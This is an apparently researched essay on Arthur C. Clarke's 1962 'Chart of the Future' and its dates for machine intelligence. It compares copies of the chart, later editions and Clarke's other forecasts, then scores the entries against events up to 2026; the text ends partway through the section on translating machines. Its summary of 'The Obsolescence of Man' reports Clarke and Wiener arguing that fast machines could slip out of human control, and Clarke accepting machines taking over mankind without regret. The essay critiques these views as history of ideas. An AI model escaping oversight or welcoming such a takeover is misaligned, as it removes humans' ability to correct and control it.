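# Arthur C. Clarke's "Chart of the Future" and its dates for machine intelligence, 1962 to 1999

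## What is the Chart of the Future, and what did it say about machines in 1962?

Arthur C. Clarke (1917–2008) was a British science fiction writer and populariser of space flight who proposed communications satellites in 1945. He and the director Stanley Kubrick created *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a film and novel featuring the thinking computer HAL.

Arthur C. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future: An Inquiry into the Limits of the Possible* (1962) is a collection of essays about what technology could ever achieve. The essays first ran in magazines, starting with *Playboy* in 1961, according to Clarke's foreword to the 1999 edition, which Arsov (2025) transcribes in *Quotes* along with much of the book. According to the blurb on the book's Goodreads page, Clarke wrote them between 1959 and 1961. The chapters cover transport, communication, time, raw materials, immortality and, near the end,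 machine intelligence. The Chart of the Future, at the back of the book, is a dated table of inventions that begins in the past and runs to 2100.

The chart has a column for each field and a row for each date, with past inventions at the top and expected ones beneath. *We are on a road to somewhere*, a column in the British engineering magazine The Engineer, lists transportation, communication, materials manufacture, biology, chemistry and physics among the fields, and describes predictions for each decade. The entries are only a few words long. Six concern computing and machine intelligence: translating machines, artificial intelligence, global library, robots, machine intelligence exceeding man's, and world brain.

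### The dates

The University of Liverpool has put a scan of the chart online under the title *Time chart full* (Clarke, 1962). The scan is from the first edition, which Gollancz published in London. The catalogue record contains none of the dates as text, so the 1962 chart has to count as unseen. The chart in the 1964 Bantam paperback also has to count as unseen. Author Wars' *Chart of the Future*, a bibliographic listing, includes that paperback among several printings. A handful of second-hand copies circulate instead, but their makers did not name the edition they copied from.

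The fullest selection from the chart comes from tinerj, a member of an American pilots' forum, and covers all six machine entries. The Engineer's column and SwayBlog's *Profiles of the Future by Arthur C Clarke review*, a repost of a Guardian book-club piece, each include two of them.

| Machine entry | tinerj | The Engineer | SwayBlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating machines | 1970 | – | 1970 |
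| Artificial intelligence | 2000 | late 1990s | – |
| Global library | 2010 | 2005 | 2000 |
| Robots | 2020 | – | – |
| Machine intelligence exceeding man's | 2080 | – | – |
| World brain | 2100 | – | – |

The copyists disagree outright only about the date of the global library, and differ slightly on artificial intelligence. The likely cause is the chart's layout. If some entries stood between two decade lines, anyone copying them had to choose the later decade, the earlier one or a date in between. This would explain the dates for the global library, which tinerj put at 2010, the Guardian reviewer at 2000, and The Engineer's writer midway between.

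Entries in other columns provide a check. All three sources give 1990 for fusion power, as expected if the entry was on a line. The Guardian reviewer says Clarke promised the languages of whales and dolphins by 1970, while The Engineer says "in the 1970s". Here again the reviewer seems to have rounded down to the earlier line, while the other writer gave the decade between the lines. Since tinerj tends to round up and the reviewer down, their agreement on 1970 for translating machines suggests that this entry was also on a line.

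The layout explains every overlap, but a change between editions could also explain them. The Guardian reviewer mentions discarding the original copy when the 1999 edition came out, so at least one column of the table probably reflects a later chart. The date for robots is the least certain. The list that tinerj posted is in date order except where "robots (2020)" comes before "global library (2010)", so 2020 may be a mistake.

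At most, we can say that the 1962 chart probably put translating machines at 1970, artificial intelligence in the late 1990s or 2000, and the global library between 2000 and 2010. The dates for robots, machines surpassing man, and the world brain come only from tinerj.

Clarke's prose helps explain some of the chart's phrases. In the chapter on communications, he expected people to use satellite circuits to call up any document they wanted from central libraries, whether Magna Carta or the timetable for the Moon. A 1962 essay of his in American Heritage came with the promise of "Every library book on your home screen". This is surely the chart's global library. The entry for translating machines is more puzzling, because in the 1999 text Clarke counts translation among the things computers had already done, along with composing music and playing good chess. He presumably meant translation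 good enough to use.

### "The Obsolescence of Man"

Clarke argues for the bolder machine entries in a late chapter, "The Obsolescence of Man". Arsov transcribes the chapter from the 1999 text and notes where the 1962 wording differed, mostly in matters of scale.

Clarke begins about a million years ago, with a primate that was not yet human and picked up sticks and stones. Using tools made an upright walk and skilled hands more advantageous and large canine teeth unnecessary, so the creatures best at using them evolved into something else. Clarke concludes that "tools invented man", and that this brought about the end of the ape-men who had first used them. He thinks the computer is itself humanity's successor, whereas the ape-men's tools turned them into their successors. On his account, technological evolution has taken over from biological evolution because it is so much faster.

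Clarke rejects as "wholly fallacious" the standard argument that a computer cannot be more intelligent than its programmers, however quickly it works, because it only follows their instructions. He cites Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). Wiener held that machines can and do go beyond some of their designers' limitations. He added that people can perhaps understand anything a machine does in principle, but if they need years to understand what it does in seconds, their criticism will come too late to matter. Clarke concludes that even machines less intelligent than people might escape control through speed alone.

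This is a good argument about control but a weaker one about intelligence, since a fast machine that nobody can supervise need not be clever. For the stronger claim about intelligence, Clarke relies on hardware. He puts the brain at about ten billion neurons, which he treats as switches, and recalls a neurophysiologist of the 1950s who said that an electronic copy would fill the Empire State Building and need Niagara Falls to cool it. That estimate assumed vacuum tubes. With transistors, Clarke wrote in 1962, the machine would fit on a single floor of the building. Electronic parts already worked a million times faster than neurons, and the mathematician John von Neumann had calculated that they could in theory be ten billion times more efficient. At that theoretical limit, a computer with the power of a brain could be as small as a matchbox.

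Clarke considers living tissue a poor engineering material. He describes the eye as a camera that evolution had to build out of water and jelly, and asks the reader to stare at the middle letter of the word PHOTOGRAPHY and notice how few of the letters around it look sharp. He adds that bodies have to grow several billionfold and then rebuild themselves continuously, which leaves little energy for thinking. He grants that life has the advantage of being able to start from nothing, since metal ores cannot assemble themselves into a computer. He therefore thinks intelligence has to arise from life, though it may discard life afterwards.

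Ten billion switches in a matchbox would not be a mind unless they were connected in the right way, and Clarke conceded in the same chapter that no one understood the full workings of the brain or expected to in the foreseeable future. He suggested that the first genuine thinking machines might be grown rather than constructed, with computers building their own circuits as they worked towards set goals, which would mean that nobody had to understand the brain first.

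Clarke's last consideration is space. People need elaborate protection to live almost anywhere in the universe, while machines can tolerate a wide range of temperatures, pressures and gravity and survive journeys lasting centuries. He also thought that hardship breeds intelligence. He argued that whales and dolphins had large brains but did little with them because their ancestors had returned to the undemanding sea, and that people who stayed on a placid Earth might suffer the same decline. The analogy is loose, since nobody had shown that living in the sea made whales less intelligent, but it explains why he expected the finest minds to be machines far from Earth.

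Clarke expected people and machines to merge, perhaps after a "brief Golden Age" of partnership. The physicist J. D. Bernal had suggested in 1929 that mechanical substitutes might replace the human body piece by piece until only the brain remained. Clarke extended this idea, expecting that the organic part would eventually become a hindrance and that people would discard it.

Clarke was not afraid of intelligent machines. He wrote that the hostile machine of the comic strips was absurd, because people who imagine it are projecting their own aggression, "inherited from the jungle", onto machines that have no such inheritance. He also held that cooperativeness rises with intelligence, and that if men and machines ever went to war, men would most likely have started it.

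The point about projection has some force, since a machine without an evolutionary past has no obvious reason to share human tempers. But Clarke had just argued that intelligence grows through "struggle and conflict", and that machines would reach their full stature by contending with space. If struggle made people aggressive, it might do the same to machines, and Clarke gives no argument for his claim that they would be cooperative. More important, hostility hardly matters to the rest of the chapter. In Clarke's account, the ape-men's successors need not have hated them, and Wiener's machines slip out of control without wishing anyone harm. Clarke could accept that outcome because he did not think the survival of the species was at stake. He wrote that no individual lives for ever, and he saw no reason to expect mankind to do so.

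### "What, not with when"

The chart at the back of the book gives dates for future developments, which may surprise readers of the introduction. Clarke opens the introduction by saying that detailed prediction is impossible and that attempts at it look ludicrous within a few years. He writes, "My only concern is with what, not with when." He wants only to mark out the borders within which possible futures must lie, and for that purpose it makes no difference whether something takes ten years or ten thousand.

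The chart also doesn't match the introduction, where Clarke writes that, at the present rate of progress, one cannot imagine a feasible invention taking more than a hundred years. Counted from 1962, that means 2062, yet tinerj's list has machines surpassing people in 2080 and the world brain in 2100. It is probably fairest to read the chart as an illustration of the order in which things might come, with the dates secondary. But a date such as the one in "artificial intelligence (2000)" is still a claim that anyone can check, whatever Clarke wrote two hundred pages earlier.

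Bantam presented its paperback of *Profiles of the Future* (Clarke, 1964) as a forecast. On the cover, it promised "how we will actually live in the year 2100 A.D.", with machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human beings, and called the contents the "Most Probable World of Tomorrow". But Clarke was writing about what was possible, and in his 1999 foreword he was still reminding readers that he had not meant the probable, "still less the desirable".

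J. Michael Crichton, then a Harvard student and later the author of *Jurassic Park*, reviewed Clarke's book for the student newspaper in April 1963. In his review, *The Shape of the Future*, he praised Clarke for avoiding the timidity of other prophets and for explaining science simply and accurately. He also warned that Clarke was "not always serious about his predictions" and that much of the discussion had overtones of science fiction. He found the space chapters the most interesting and the least whimsical. He mentioned immortality, artificial life and meetings with extraterrestrials, describing them as only fifty years off, but wrote nothing about thinking machines.

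### Eighty years between thinking and surpassing

The strangest thing about the machine entries is the gap of about eighty years between artificial intelligence, around 2000, and machine intelligence exceeding man's, in 2080. On those dates, people would spend a whole lifetime alongside machines that can think, but not as well as they do. The layout leaves some uncertainty, but even if tinerj rounded 2080 up from somewhere in the 2070s and artificial intelligence belongs in the late 1990s, the gap is still at least seventy years.

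This interval seems too long to be the Golden Age of partnership, which Clarke called brief. The extracts that Arsov transcribes contain no argument for a long delay, and most of what they contain suggests a short one. Clarke writes that machines may well be more intelligent than men "in the very near future", and his hardware figures suggest much the same. The brain packs its ten billion neurons into a tenth of a cubic foot, a density of a hundred billion per cubic foot. Engineers could fit a hundred thousand components into a cubic foot in the 1950s, about a million in the 1960s and some hundreds of millions by the 1970s, a figure that Clarke must have added or reworded after 1962. The brain was still roughly a thousand times denser. Electronics would match it in about thirty years at the slower of the two rates, tenfold a decade, and in about fifteen at the faster. Either way, that happens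 around the end of the century, when the chart has artificial intelligence only arriving.

Clarke comes closest there to giving a reason for delay when he admits that nobody understood how the brain works. If builders needed that knowledge to get from a modest machine mind to a superior one, eighty years might be about right. But they would not need it if machines grew their own circuits. Clarke's argument about speed is also a reason to doubt a long delay, because a machine as able as a person and a million times faster would already have surpassed its makers in most of the ways that matter.

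Within a decade of the first edition, Clarke was giving a very different date. Speaking at Caltech around 1970, he named two developments after which "all bets are off" and any discussion of the future would be meaningless. One was contact with intelligent extraterrestrials. The other was the ultra-intelligent machine, one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, which he said would "probably happen by the year 2001".

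That remark suggests Clarke may have chosen 2080 for a reason unrelated to computers. The chart was meant to run to 2100, and an event that cancels every later forecast is hard to place anywhere but near the bottom. This is a guess about his motives, and a more mundane explanation fits the book just as well. Clarke says in the introduction that where two developments compete, he has described each as if the other did not exist. He may have filled in the chart the same way, without considering how a thinking machine in 2000 would affect his forecasts for the next eighty years.

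## What did the later editions change?

Clarke revised *Profiles of the Future* in 1973, 1982 and 1999, and could have changed the chart's dates each time. Every revision seems to have kept a chart, but none of the three later charts were seen for this report. Only one reader, the Guardian's 2011 reviewer, gives dates that probably come from one of them. Clarke's changes to the essays are easier to trace because Arsov compared the 1999 text with the 1962 text.

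### The editions

Pan published the 1973 revision in Britain as a paperback labelled "Revised edition", and Harper & Row published it in the United States, as a library record confirms. A blurb that seems to date from this revision says that Clarke had made corrections and comments where necessary, but that "even the remarkable events of the last decade have dated it very little", since the book was about ultimate possibilities. That was a fair defence of the essays but not of the chart, whose 1970 date for translating machines had probably just passed.

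The next revision, the third edition, dates from 1982, though some readers date it to 1983 or 1984. Gollancz published the hardback in 1982, Pan reprinted it in 1983, and Holt, Rinehart and Winston published it in the United States in 1984. The publication note in Clarke's Pan paperback reads "Revised editions published 1973, 1982", and Clarke also gives 1982 in his 1999 foreword, where he leaves out the 1973 revision. The Guardian reviewer and the blog essay *Profiling the future* (2013) both give 1983, presumably from the Pan paperback. Another blog review, *Profiles of the Future by Arthur C. Clarke* (2010), describes the text as "revised through 1984", which points to the American edition.

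The edition numbers are also easy to confuse. Gollancz called Clarke's 1982 hardback the "Second revised edition", meaning the second revision and therefore the third edition. Arsov uses the same phrase for the 1973 book.

Gollancz published the Millennium Edition in 1999, and Indigo reprinted it in paperback in 2000. According to the bibliographic notes on the Indigo printing, Clarke revised the essays again, added commentary and dropped "Cosmic Engineering", an essay in the 1982 edition.

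### The chart in each edition

The best evidence that the chart survived each revision is a set of entries at Author Wars. The site lists the original chart of 1962, a *Chart of the Future (Second Edition)* dated 1973, a *Chart of the Future (Third Edition)* dated 1982 and a *Chart of the Future (Millennium Edition)* dated 1999. The four entries suggest four different charts, but only weakly, because they include none of the chart's contents and the way the site sorts the printings is hard to believe. Clarke may still have redrawn the chart each time.

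The 1982 hardback, the 1983 Pan paperback and the American edition each have 255 pages and should contain the same revision. Yet Author Wars lists the American edition under the 1962 chart, the hardback under the 1973 chart and the Pan paperback under the 1982 chart. Unless three publishers printed different charts in the same revision, at least two of those placings are wrong. The label "Second revised edition" could easily have caused the hardback to be listed under the wrong chart, but it would not explain the American edition's placing. The listing is therefore decent evidence that each edition had a chart, but weak evidence that the charts differed.

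The 1973 and 1982 editions probably included a chart, but it is unknown whether Clarke had redrawn or annotated it. The blurb's "corrections and comments" may or may not apply to the chart. The 2010 blog review describes how Clarke updated the third edition's essays to reflect developments in communications and computing, but it does not mention the chart. There is slightly more evidence for the 1999 edition, because the Guardian reviewer gives some dates.

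In the table, "reported" means a named reader gives the date, and "not found" means no source ties a date to that edition. No date was taken directly from an edition. The second column covers copies of the chart whose makers didn't say which edition they used, and these are still the best guide to the 1962 edition.

| Machine entry | No edition named | 1962 | 1973 | 1982 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
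| Translating machines | Reported: 1970 (tinerj) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Reported, probably from this edition: 1970 (SwayBlog) |
| Artificial intelligence | Reported: 2000 (tinerj), late 1990s (The Engineer) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Global library | Reported: 2010 (tinerj), 2005 (The Engineer) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Reported, probably from this edition: 2000 (SwayBlog) |
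| Robots | Reported: 2020 (tinerj) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Machine intelligence exceeding man's | Reported: 2080 (tinerj) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| World brain | Reported: 2100 (tinerj) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The two dates in the last column depend on which edition the Guardian reviewer was reading. It was almost certainly the Millennium Edition or a reprint of it. The reviewer follows the book's history up to 1999 and, no longer having the older copy, complains that it is hard to tell amended passages from original ones. The repost of the review on SwayBlog has no byline, but it ends with a notice of a forthcoming book by Tim Radford, formerly the Guardian's science editor. He probably wrote the review.

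If the reviewer also took the dates from that book, then Clarke left at least some expired dates in the 1999 chart, which still listed translating machines by 1970 and fusion power by 1990. This is probable but not proven. The reviewer could instead have used a scan of the chart, which had been on the web for years by 2011. Clarke might also have marked the failed predictions in some way that a short review had no room to mention.

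Clarke may have kept the expired dates as a historical record, much as he chose to reprint his 1962 chapter on communications almost untouched, and still have changed dates that lay ahead. He had little reason to revise the machine entries. Only the date for translating machines had passed by 1973 or by 1982, and in 1999 artificial intelligence was at most a few years overdue. The entry for machines surpassing man, which matters most here, was still some eighty years off, and nobody reports its date from any named edition.

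*Profiling the future* mentions a timeline of the twenty-first century that Clarke wrote in 1999, partly tongue in cheek. It is separate from the chart, though easy to mistake for a revision of it. The timeline is probably the one in *Arthur C. Clarke Offers His Vision of the Future*, on Writings by Ray Kurzweil, the website of the American inventor and forecaster. In it, Prince Harry flies in space in 2013, Clarke spends his hundredth birthday in orbit, and artificial intelligence "reaches human levels" in 2020. The 2020 date doesn't show what the Millennium Edition predicted, but it does suggest that Clarke no longer expected thinking machines around 2000, whether or not he had changed the chart.

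### "The Obsolescence of Man" in 1962 and 1999

The clearest change to the chapter on machine intelligence is in the size of an artificial brain. In the 1962 edition, transistors shrink it from the size of the Empire State Building to a single floor. By 1999 Clarke had added the microchip, and the machine could in theory fit "inside a human skull". He then added in brackets, "Stop Press: now read 'matchbox'". According to Arsov, this note appears only in the 1999 edition. Its wording suggests that the skull comparison came from an earlier revision, which Clarke was now updating.

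Clarke did not revise a later passage in the chapter to match this change. In both versions, that passage uses von Neumann's calculation to arrive at the matchbox as the theoretical limit, which Clarke calls a "slightly shattering thought". But the 1999 version has already presented the matchbox as the latest news several paragraphs earlier.

The figures for electronic components have the same problem. At the 1950s density of a hundred thousand per cubic foot, ten billion components would fill a hundred thousand cubic feet, or ten thousand square feet of floor under a ten-foot ceiling. This agrees well with the 1962 text. But the series in the 1999 text stops in the 1970s, with the brain still a thousand times denser than electronics. At that density an artificial brain would need about a hundred cubic feet, far more than the volume of a skull. Clarke probably wrote the 1970s figure for the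 1982 edition and never updated it, although he did update the conclusion that depended on it.

His insertion about chess is just as awkward. Clarke lists things computers had already done, ending with chess, and then adds a bracket on Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, calling its win "already regarded as a turning point in history". In the next sentence he calls the achievements on the list, chess included, "infant *jeux d'esprit*", or trifles, and much less important than the breach in the barrier between brain and machine. Both judgements are defensible, but they fit poorly together.

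Most of the other changes Arsov found in the chapter are topical. The space probes with "tiny brains" were Prospectors and Rangers in 1962 and are Voyagers and Pathfinders in 1999. The submarines that share the sea with the whales carry a hundred megatons instead of sixteen. In 1962 Clarke wondered what Bernal, by then sixty, thought of his "youthful indiscretion" of 1929. In the later text, Clarke instead gives the year Bernal died and takes credit for bullying someone into reprinting Bernal's book.

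None of these changes affects the argument. In the 1999 edition, Clarke still writes that the machine is "going to take over", and he still finds nothing in that to regret. He still calls most computers "high-speed morons" that can only follow instructions, and still thinks people are wrong to take comfort from this. By then he knew that building a machine like HAL had proved much harder than expected, but he put that in a postscript and left the chapter's forecast unchanged.

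Elsewhere in the book, Clarke was more willing to retreat. A comparison that sent the liner *Queen Elizabeth* to Mars in the 1962 edition later sent an unnamed liner to the Moon, and in another passage "within another generation" became "soon". But Arsov also found that Clarke had added "surely" to a forecast, and took this as a sign that his optimism had grown with age. The two retreats fit the slowdown in space travel after the Moon landings. Computers, by contrast, had improved so quickly that Clarke could revise nearly every hardware figure in his own favour. Faster and smaller parts supported his case that a machine could match the brain in scale, but gave less support to the idea that anyone knew how to make it think. The 1999 chapter still contains his admission that no one understands the brain's full workings.

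In the later text, Clarke also writes that machines may well be more intelligent than men "in the very near future". Arsov has no note on this phrase, but he has none on the Deep Blue bracket either, which cannot be older than 1997, so the lack of a note is only weak evidence that the phrase dates from 1962. Clarke either kept the phrase for thirty-seven years or added it later, in which case he had grown more confident about machines than the 2080 date on tinerj's list would suggest.

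## What did Clarke say he had hit and missed?

Clarke assessed his own predictions in the Millennium Edition's foreword and in notes before and after several chapters. In the notes that Arsov transcribes, he discusses the essays but never mentions the Chart of the Future. No comment by Clarke on the chart has turned up from the 1973 or 1982 revisions either. His remarks about HAL and the dates he gave elsewhere are therefore the best evidence of what he thought of his dates for machine intelligence.

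### Space and transport

In the 1999 foreword, Clarke writes that he never doubted people would land on the Moon and send probes to the planets, but that he had not expected to live to see it. He had expected even less that people would reach the Moon and then abandon it. He would not guess how long they would stay away, because that depended on politics and economics as much as on technology. This admission is significant because in the introduction he had left politics and economics out of the book, on the grounds that only technology follows laws a forecaster can extrapolate.

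He also looked back at *Prelude to Space*, a novel he wrote in 1947. In it, a rocket hits the Moon in 1959, the year the Soviet probe Lunik II did. Manned satellites follow in 1970 and a Moon landing in 1978, and both actually happened nine years earlier. Clarke writes that most people had thought these dates wildly optimistic, and that they now showed his "innate conservatism". Part of that passage may date from 1962, since Yuri Gagarin had orbited the Earth the year before and Arsov notes no change in the wording.

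The joke about conservatism fits badly with the foreword. Clarke was sixty in 1978, so if he had expected a landing that year, he would also have expected to see it. He explained the discrepancy in the preamble to his 2001 timeline, which Flashbak's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts The World In 2100* reprints. He says there that he thought 1978 wildly optimistic when he suggested it in 1951, the year the novel came out, so he was evidently willing to print a date he did not believe.

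In the same preamble he admits to a mistake in the other direction, a date that was too early. In 1971, while the Apollo landings were still going on, he had predicted that people would reach Mars in 1994. By 2001 he thought they would be lucky to get there by 2010.

The chapter on hovercraft embarrassed Clarke most. He left it almost unchanged as an example of the perils of prediction, and added a postscript conceding that things had not worked out that way, "yet". Hovercraft had caught on as ferries and military transports, but the family model had not, because it was noisy, burned too much fuel and tended to disturb the ground beneath it. Clarke had imported a four-seater into Sri Lanka, torn its skirt on a pile of brushwood and given it to a university. He also called Concorde a technological triumph and an economic disaster.

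Engineers had built hovercraft, Concorde and spacecraft that reached the Moon, and they all worked, but few people wanted to go on paying for them. Thinking machines were a different problem for Clarke because nobody knew how to build one.

### Communications

Clarke reprinted his 1962 chapter on communications, "Voices from the Sky", with only minor corrections, because it "started to become history three years later". He presumably means 1965, when the first commercial communications satellite, Early Bird, went into orbit. In the postscript he writes that virtually everything in the chapter had happened, far sooner than he imagined, though sometimes in a different form. He had not foreseen that the fax machine and the personal computer would bring most of these services into every home.

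The one failure he names is the paperless office. In the chapter, he had predicted that people would read the news on a screen and print only what they needed, "saving whole forests for posterity". In the postscript, he reports that people were cutting down the world's forests faster than ever.

Clarke judged himself generously, but the chapter does deserve high marks. In it, everyone carries a telephone that can reach anyone on Earth and show its owner's position. Executives work from home through computer keyboards, and firms rent space for their files in distant computers. *March Books 8) Profiles of the Future, by Arthur C. Clarke*, a review on the blog From the Heart of Europe, credits him with predicting global media, satellite navigation, teleconferencing and ebooks. But Clarke also predicted that satellite television would make censorship impossible and that surgeons would operate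 on patients a world away. By 1999, censorship was still possible and remote surgery had barely begun, and he mentions neither prediction in the postscript.

Clarke's claim that it all came sooner than he imagined is true only of what he imagined in 1962. In his 1970 talk at Caltech, he expected homes to have a communications console within ten years, with a screen, camera, keyboard, microphone and probably a printer. Anyone would be able to exchange pictures and text with anyone else, and the newspaper in its familiar form would be extinct. Very few homes had anything like that console in 1980. His predictions were too cautious at first and too bold around 1970, as they had been for space travel.

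Clarke's closest comment on the global library is in the 1999 foreword. He says that in 1962 he would have believed that a book-sized object could one day hold a whole library, but not that he could find any word in it instantly and display it in dozens of typefaces. The Caltech talk is consistent with this, since he expected people to call up any book ever printed by dialling a number of twenty or thirty digits. He foresaw the library and the means of delivery, but thought readers would need to know exactly what they were looking for.

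### HAL

Clarke dates "The Obsolescence of Man" to "6 BH", six years before HAL, and says that many of its ideas are now taken for granted. He admits that "even 1992" seemed a reasonable date for HAL when he and Kubrick were working on the script, between 1964 and 1968. He says that a computer with anything like HAL's abilities has since proved far harder to create than any of the enthusiasts for artificial intelligence imagined, and that some of their predictions are now embarrassing to read.

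The 1992 date comes from the film, in which HAL gives 12 January of that year as the day it became operational. The year is 1997 in Clarke's novel, which Stork (1997) quotes in *HAL's Legacy*. *HAL Origins*, an online copy of text from Stork's book, explains the later date by saying that nobody would send a nine-year-old computer on the most advanced space mission in history. On that account, the extra five years have no bearing on how hard Clarke thought HAL would be to build.

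According to *HAL Origins*, the only scene Clarke considered technologically implausible at the time for the year 2001 was the one in which HAL reads the astronauts' lips, though he was also unsure whether computers would have natural-sounding speech by then. He seems to have taken for granted that HAL would understand the words it lip-read. In the postscript, he finds it ironic that researchers were now working intensively on lip-reading.

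Stork's book came out in the year of HAL's birthday in the novel, and its contributors thought engineers could soon build a computer of HAL's size and power. The hard part was giving it common sense and knowledge of the world, which it would need to follow ordinary speech or describe an ordinary scene, and engineers were nowhere near doing that. Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT who had advised on the film, blamed his own field. He argued that early progress had made researchers overconfident, so they moved on to practical problems such as chess and speech recognition before working out the principles of learning and reasoning.

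Other contributors proposed different remedies, from scanning a human brain to typing in common-sense facts by hand. But the overall picture fits the 1962 chapter quite well. Clarke correctly expected the hardware and conceded that nobody understood the brain, but he underestimated how much that lack of understanding would matter.

Clarke was also unfair to blame the enthusiasts, because he had been one of them. In the postscript, as Arsov transcribes it, he does not mention the forecasts he had made in his own name, at least one of which was bolder than anything in the film.

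### The dates he gave elsewhere

Clarke gives no date for the first thinking machine in "The Mind of the Machine," an essay he published in *Playboy* in 1968, the year *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out. He quotes the MIT computer scientist Oliver Selfridge, who said that only a "rabid fringe" believed computers were already thinking. Clarke bets that the fringe will be right in the long run.

Clarke was much more definite about what would happen next. He expected intelligent machines to improve themselves rapidly and be replaced by ultra-intelligent ones within a few computer generations, each perhaps only months long. He cited the British statistician I. J. Good, who called the first ultra-intelligent machine the last invention that people need make. He also quoted Minsky, who thought it unreasonable to suppose that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop.

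This view is inconsistent with the chart, which put eighty years between artificial intelligence and machines that surpass people. Clarke may have changed his mind after 1962, since Good published his argument only in 1965.

The essay is vaguer about how soon all this would begin. Clarke writes that ultra-intelligent machines lie "just below our horizon" and that in a few more years it will be too late to choose how to live with them. But he allows fifty years to bring everyone up to the level of the average college graduate, which he thinks people will need to survive among thinking machines. He suspects that computers will go on helping the economy for some decades, and expects human skills to become unsaleable well before the late twenty-first century. A reader could infer almost any date between the 1970s and the middle of the twenty-first century.

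Clarke named a specific year in a talk at Caltech. The printed talk is undated, but its references to satellites place it in 1970. Clarke describes Early Bird, launched in April 1965, as five years old, and says the first Intelsat IV satellite is due to launch the following year. That satellite went up in January 1971.

His talk was about life in 2001. He began by saying that nobody knew when ultra-intelligent machines would arrive, then said it would probably be by 2001. The topic may well have suggested the year. He spent the rest of the talk on a world without such machines, in which the housewife of 2001 has a home computer to mind the children and perhaps an improved chimpanzee for a servant. He could hardly have included the machines, since no forecast would hold once they arrived. But he gave the 2001 date as a reservation before starting his forecasts, and he based none of them on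 it.

*Arthur C. Clarke's July 20, 2019*, a 1986 book about life in the twenty-first century, is poor evidence of what Clarke expected, despite its title. The critic David Langford complained in a review that Clarke wrote only the introduction and epilogue, and that fourteen other people wrote the rest.

Clarke's last dated forecast is the timeline that Reader's Digest published in 2001, though he may have written it in 1999. In the text that Flashbak reprints, AI reaches human level in 2020, and from then on there are "two intelligent species on Earth". According to Writings by Ray Kurzweil, Clarke gave the same year in November 2001, when he spoke by video link to about five hundred students and teachers in Massachusetts. The two versions differ on some other events, so their agreement supports 2020 as the year he forecast. Open Culture's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts in 2001 What the World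 Will Look By* dates human-level AI "by 2030", but only because its summary groups the entries by decade.

Kurzweil, who was on the panel, thought Clarke's near-term energy dates were at least a decade too early but found many of his predictions about intelligent machines insightful. In the preamble, Clarke writes only that the events not already scheduled "could happen", and he invites readers to check his accuracy on the last day of 2100.

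The timeline has the same oddity as the chart, because thinking machines arrive and the next eighty years of human history continue much as they would have without them. Hayadan, an Israeli science site, describes AI as developing faster after 2020, but Flashbak's text doesn't mention it after that point. People give up work in the 2040s because they have a device that can make any object, and in 2095 human explorers set off for the stars.

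### Did his date move?

The table puts the forecasts in the order Clarke made them. A dash means that he gave no forecast of that kind.

| Made in | Forecast | Machine on a level with people | Machine that surpasses people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962, if the copy follows the first edition | Chart of the Future, from tinerj | 2000 | 2080 |
| 1964–68 | Film of *2001*, from *HAL Origins* | 1992 | – |
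| 1968 | Novel of *2001*, from Stork | 1997 | – |
| 1968 | Essay in Playboy | No year | Soon after the first intelligent machines |
| 1970 | Caltech talk by Clarke | – | Probably by 2001 |
| 2001, perhaps written in 1999 | Timeline, from Flashbak | 2020 | – |

In the 1960s, Clarke moved his date for a machine as intelligent as people slightly earlier, and by the end of the century he had moved it about twenty years later. All his dates fall within twenty-eight years of one another, and each was roughly twenty to forty years away when he gave it. The move to a later date is easy to explain, since by then he knew that no computer like HAL had been built on schedule. The move to an earlier date may not reflect a change of mind, because the film was set in 2001 and needed a computer that was already in service.

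His date for machines that surpass people changed far more. It moved nearly eighty years earlier between the chart and the Caltech talk, and after that he seems to have stopped giving one. The form he was writing in explains more of this than his audience does. In prose, he argued that machines would overtake people soon after equalling them, but in a table of future events he gave thinking machines their own entry and then went on to the next invention. His audience might explain some of the change, since he gave the boldest date at a technical university, but he was just as bold in Playboy about how quickly machines would go from equalling people to surpassing them.

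This supports the view that the chart's 2080 entry was never his considered forecast for AI. That date conflicts with the reasoning in his chapter, the 1968 essay and the 1970 talk, and he doesn't defend it in any of these sources. The case is much weaker for the entry that puts artificial intelligence at 2000, which falls among the dates he gave elsewhere and was no more casual than those dates. He shared HAL's date with a film director, gave the Caltech date with a warning that nobody knew, and wrote the timeline partly as a joke.

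Clarke also kept the chart in the book through three revisions. In 1999, its date for artificial intelligence, 2000, was a year away. The postscript on HAL was the obvious place to withdraw that date, but Clarke used the postscript to test himself against the film.

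## How do the machine entries look in 2026?

The chart doesn't define its entries, and most of the machine entries are two or three words long, so anyone who scores them has to supply the tests. The table gives each entry a weak reading, the least that would make the phrase true, and a strong reading, closer to what Clarke described in his essays. The dates are from tinerj, except for the global library, which is listed with all three of its reported dates. "Too early" means that Clarke's date fell before the event.

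| Machine entry | Weak reading | Error | Strong reading | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating machines (1970) | An organisation uses one routinely: 1964 | 6 years too late | Anyone can get a usable translation of ordinary text: 2016 | 46 years too early |
| Artificial intelligence (2000) | A computer beats the best person at something that takes thought: 1997 | 3 years too late | A computer passes for a person in conversation: 2025 | 25 years too early |
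| Global library (2000, 2005 or 2010) | People at home can read a million whole books: 2009 | From 9 years too early to 1 year too late | People at home can read any library book: not yet | At least 16 to 26 years too early |
| Robots (2020) | A factory uses one: 1961 | 59 years too late | A robot does general housework: not yet | At least 6 years too early |
| Machine intelligence exceeding man's (2080) | A computer does creative intellectual work that had defeated the best people: 2026 | 54 years too late | A computer surpasses people at every intellectual activity: not yet | Not due |
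| World brain (2100) | Too vague to score | – | One machine advises the whole world: not yet | Not due |

### Translating machines

Government offices were already using translating machines by 1970, although the Guardian's reviewer called that date wrong. From 1964 the US Air Force used an IBM system called Mark II at a base in Ohio to translate Russian scientific papers into rough English, and in 1970 it switched to a program called Systran. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had a system from Georgetown University. The readers were specialists who knew the subject and could put up with bad prose.

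Few people at the time thought the results were good. In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported, in *Language and Machines*, that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It found that correcting the Air Force machine's output cost more than having a translator start from scratch. So the reviewer was right about the kind of machine most readers would have imagined.

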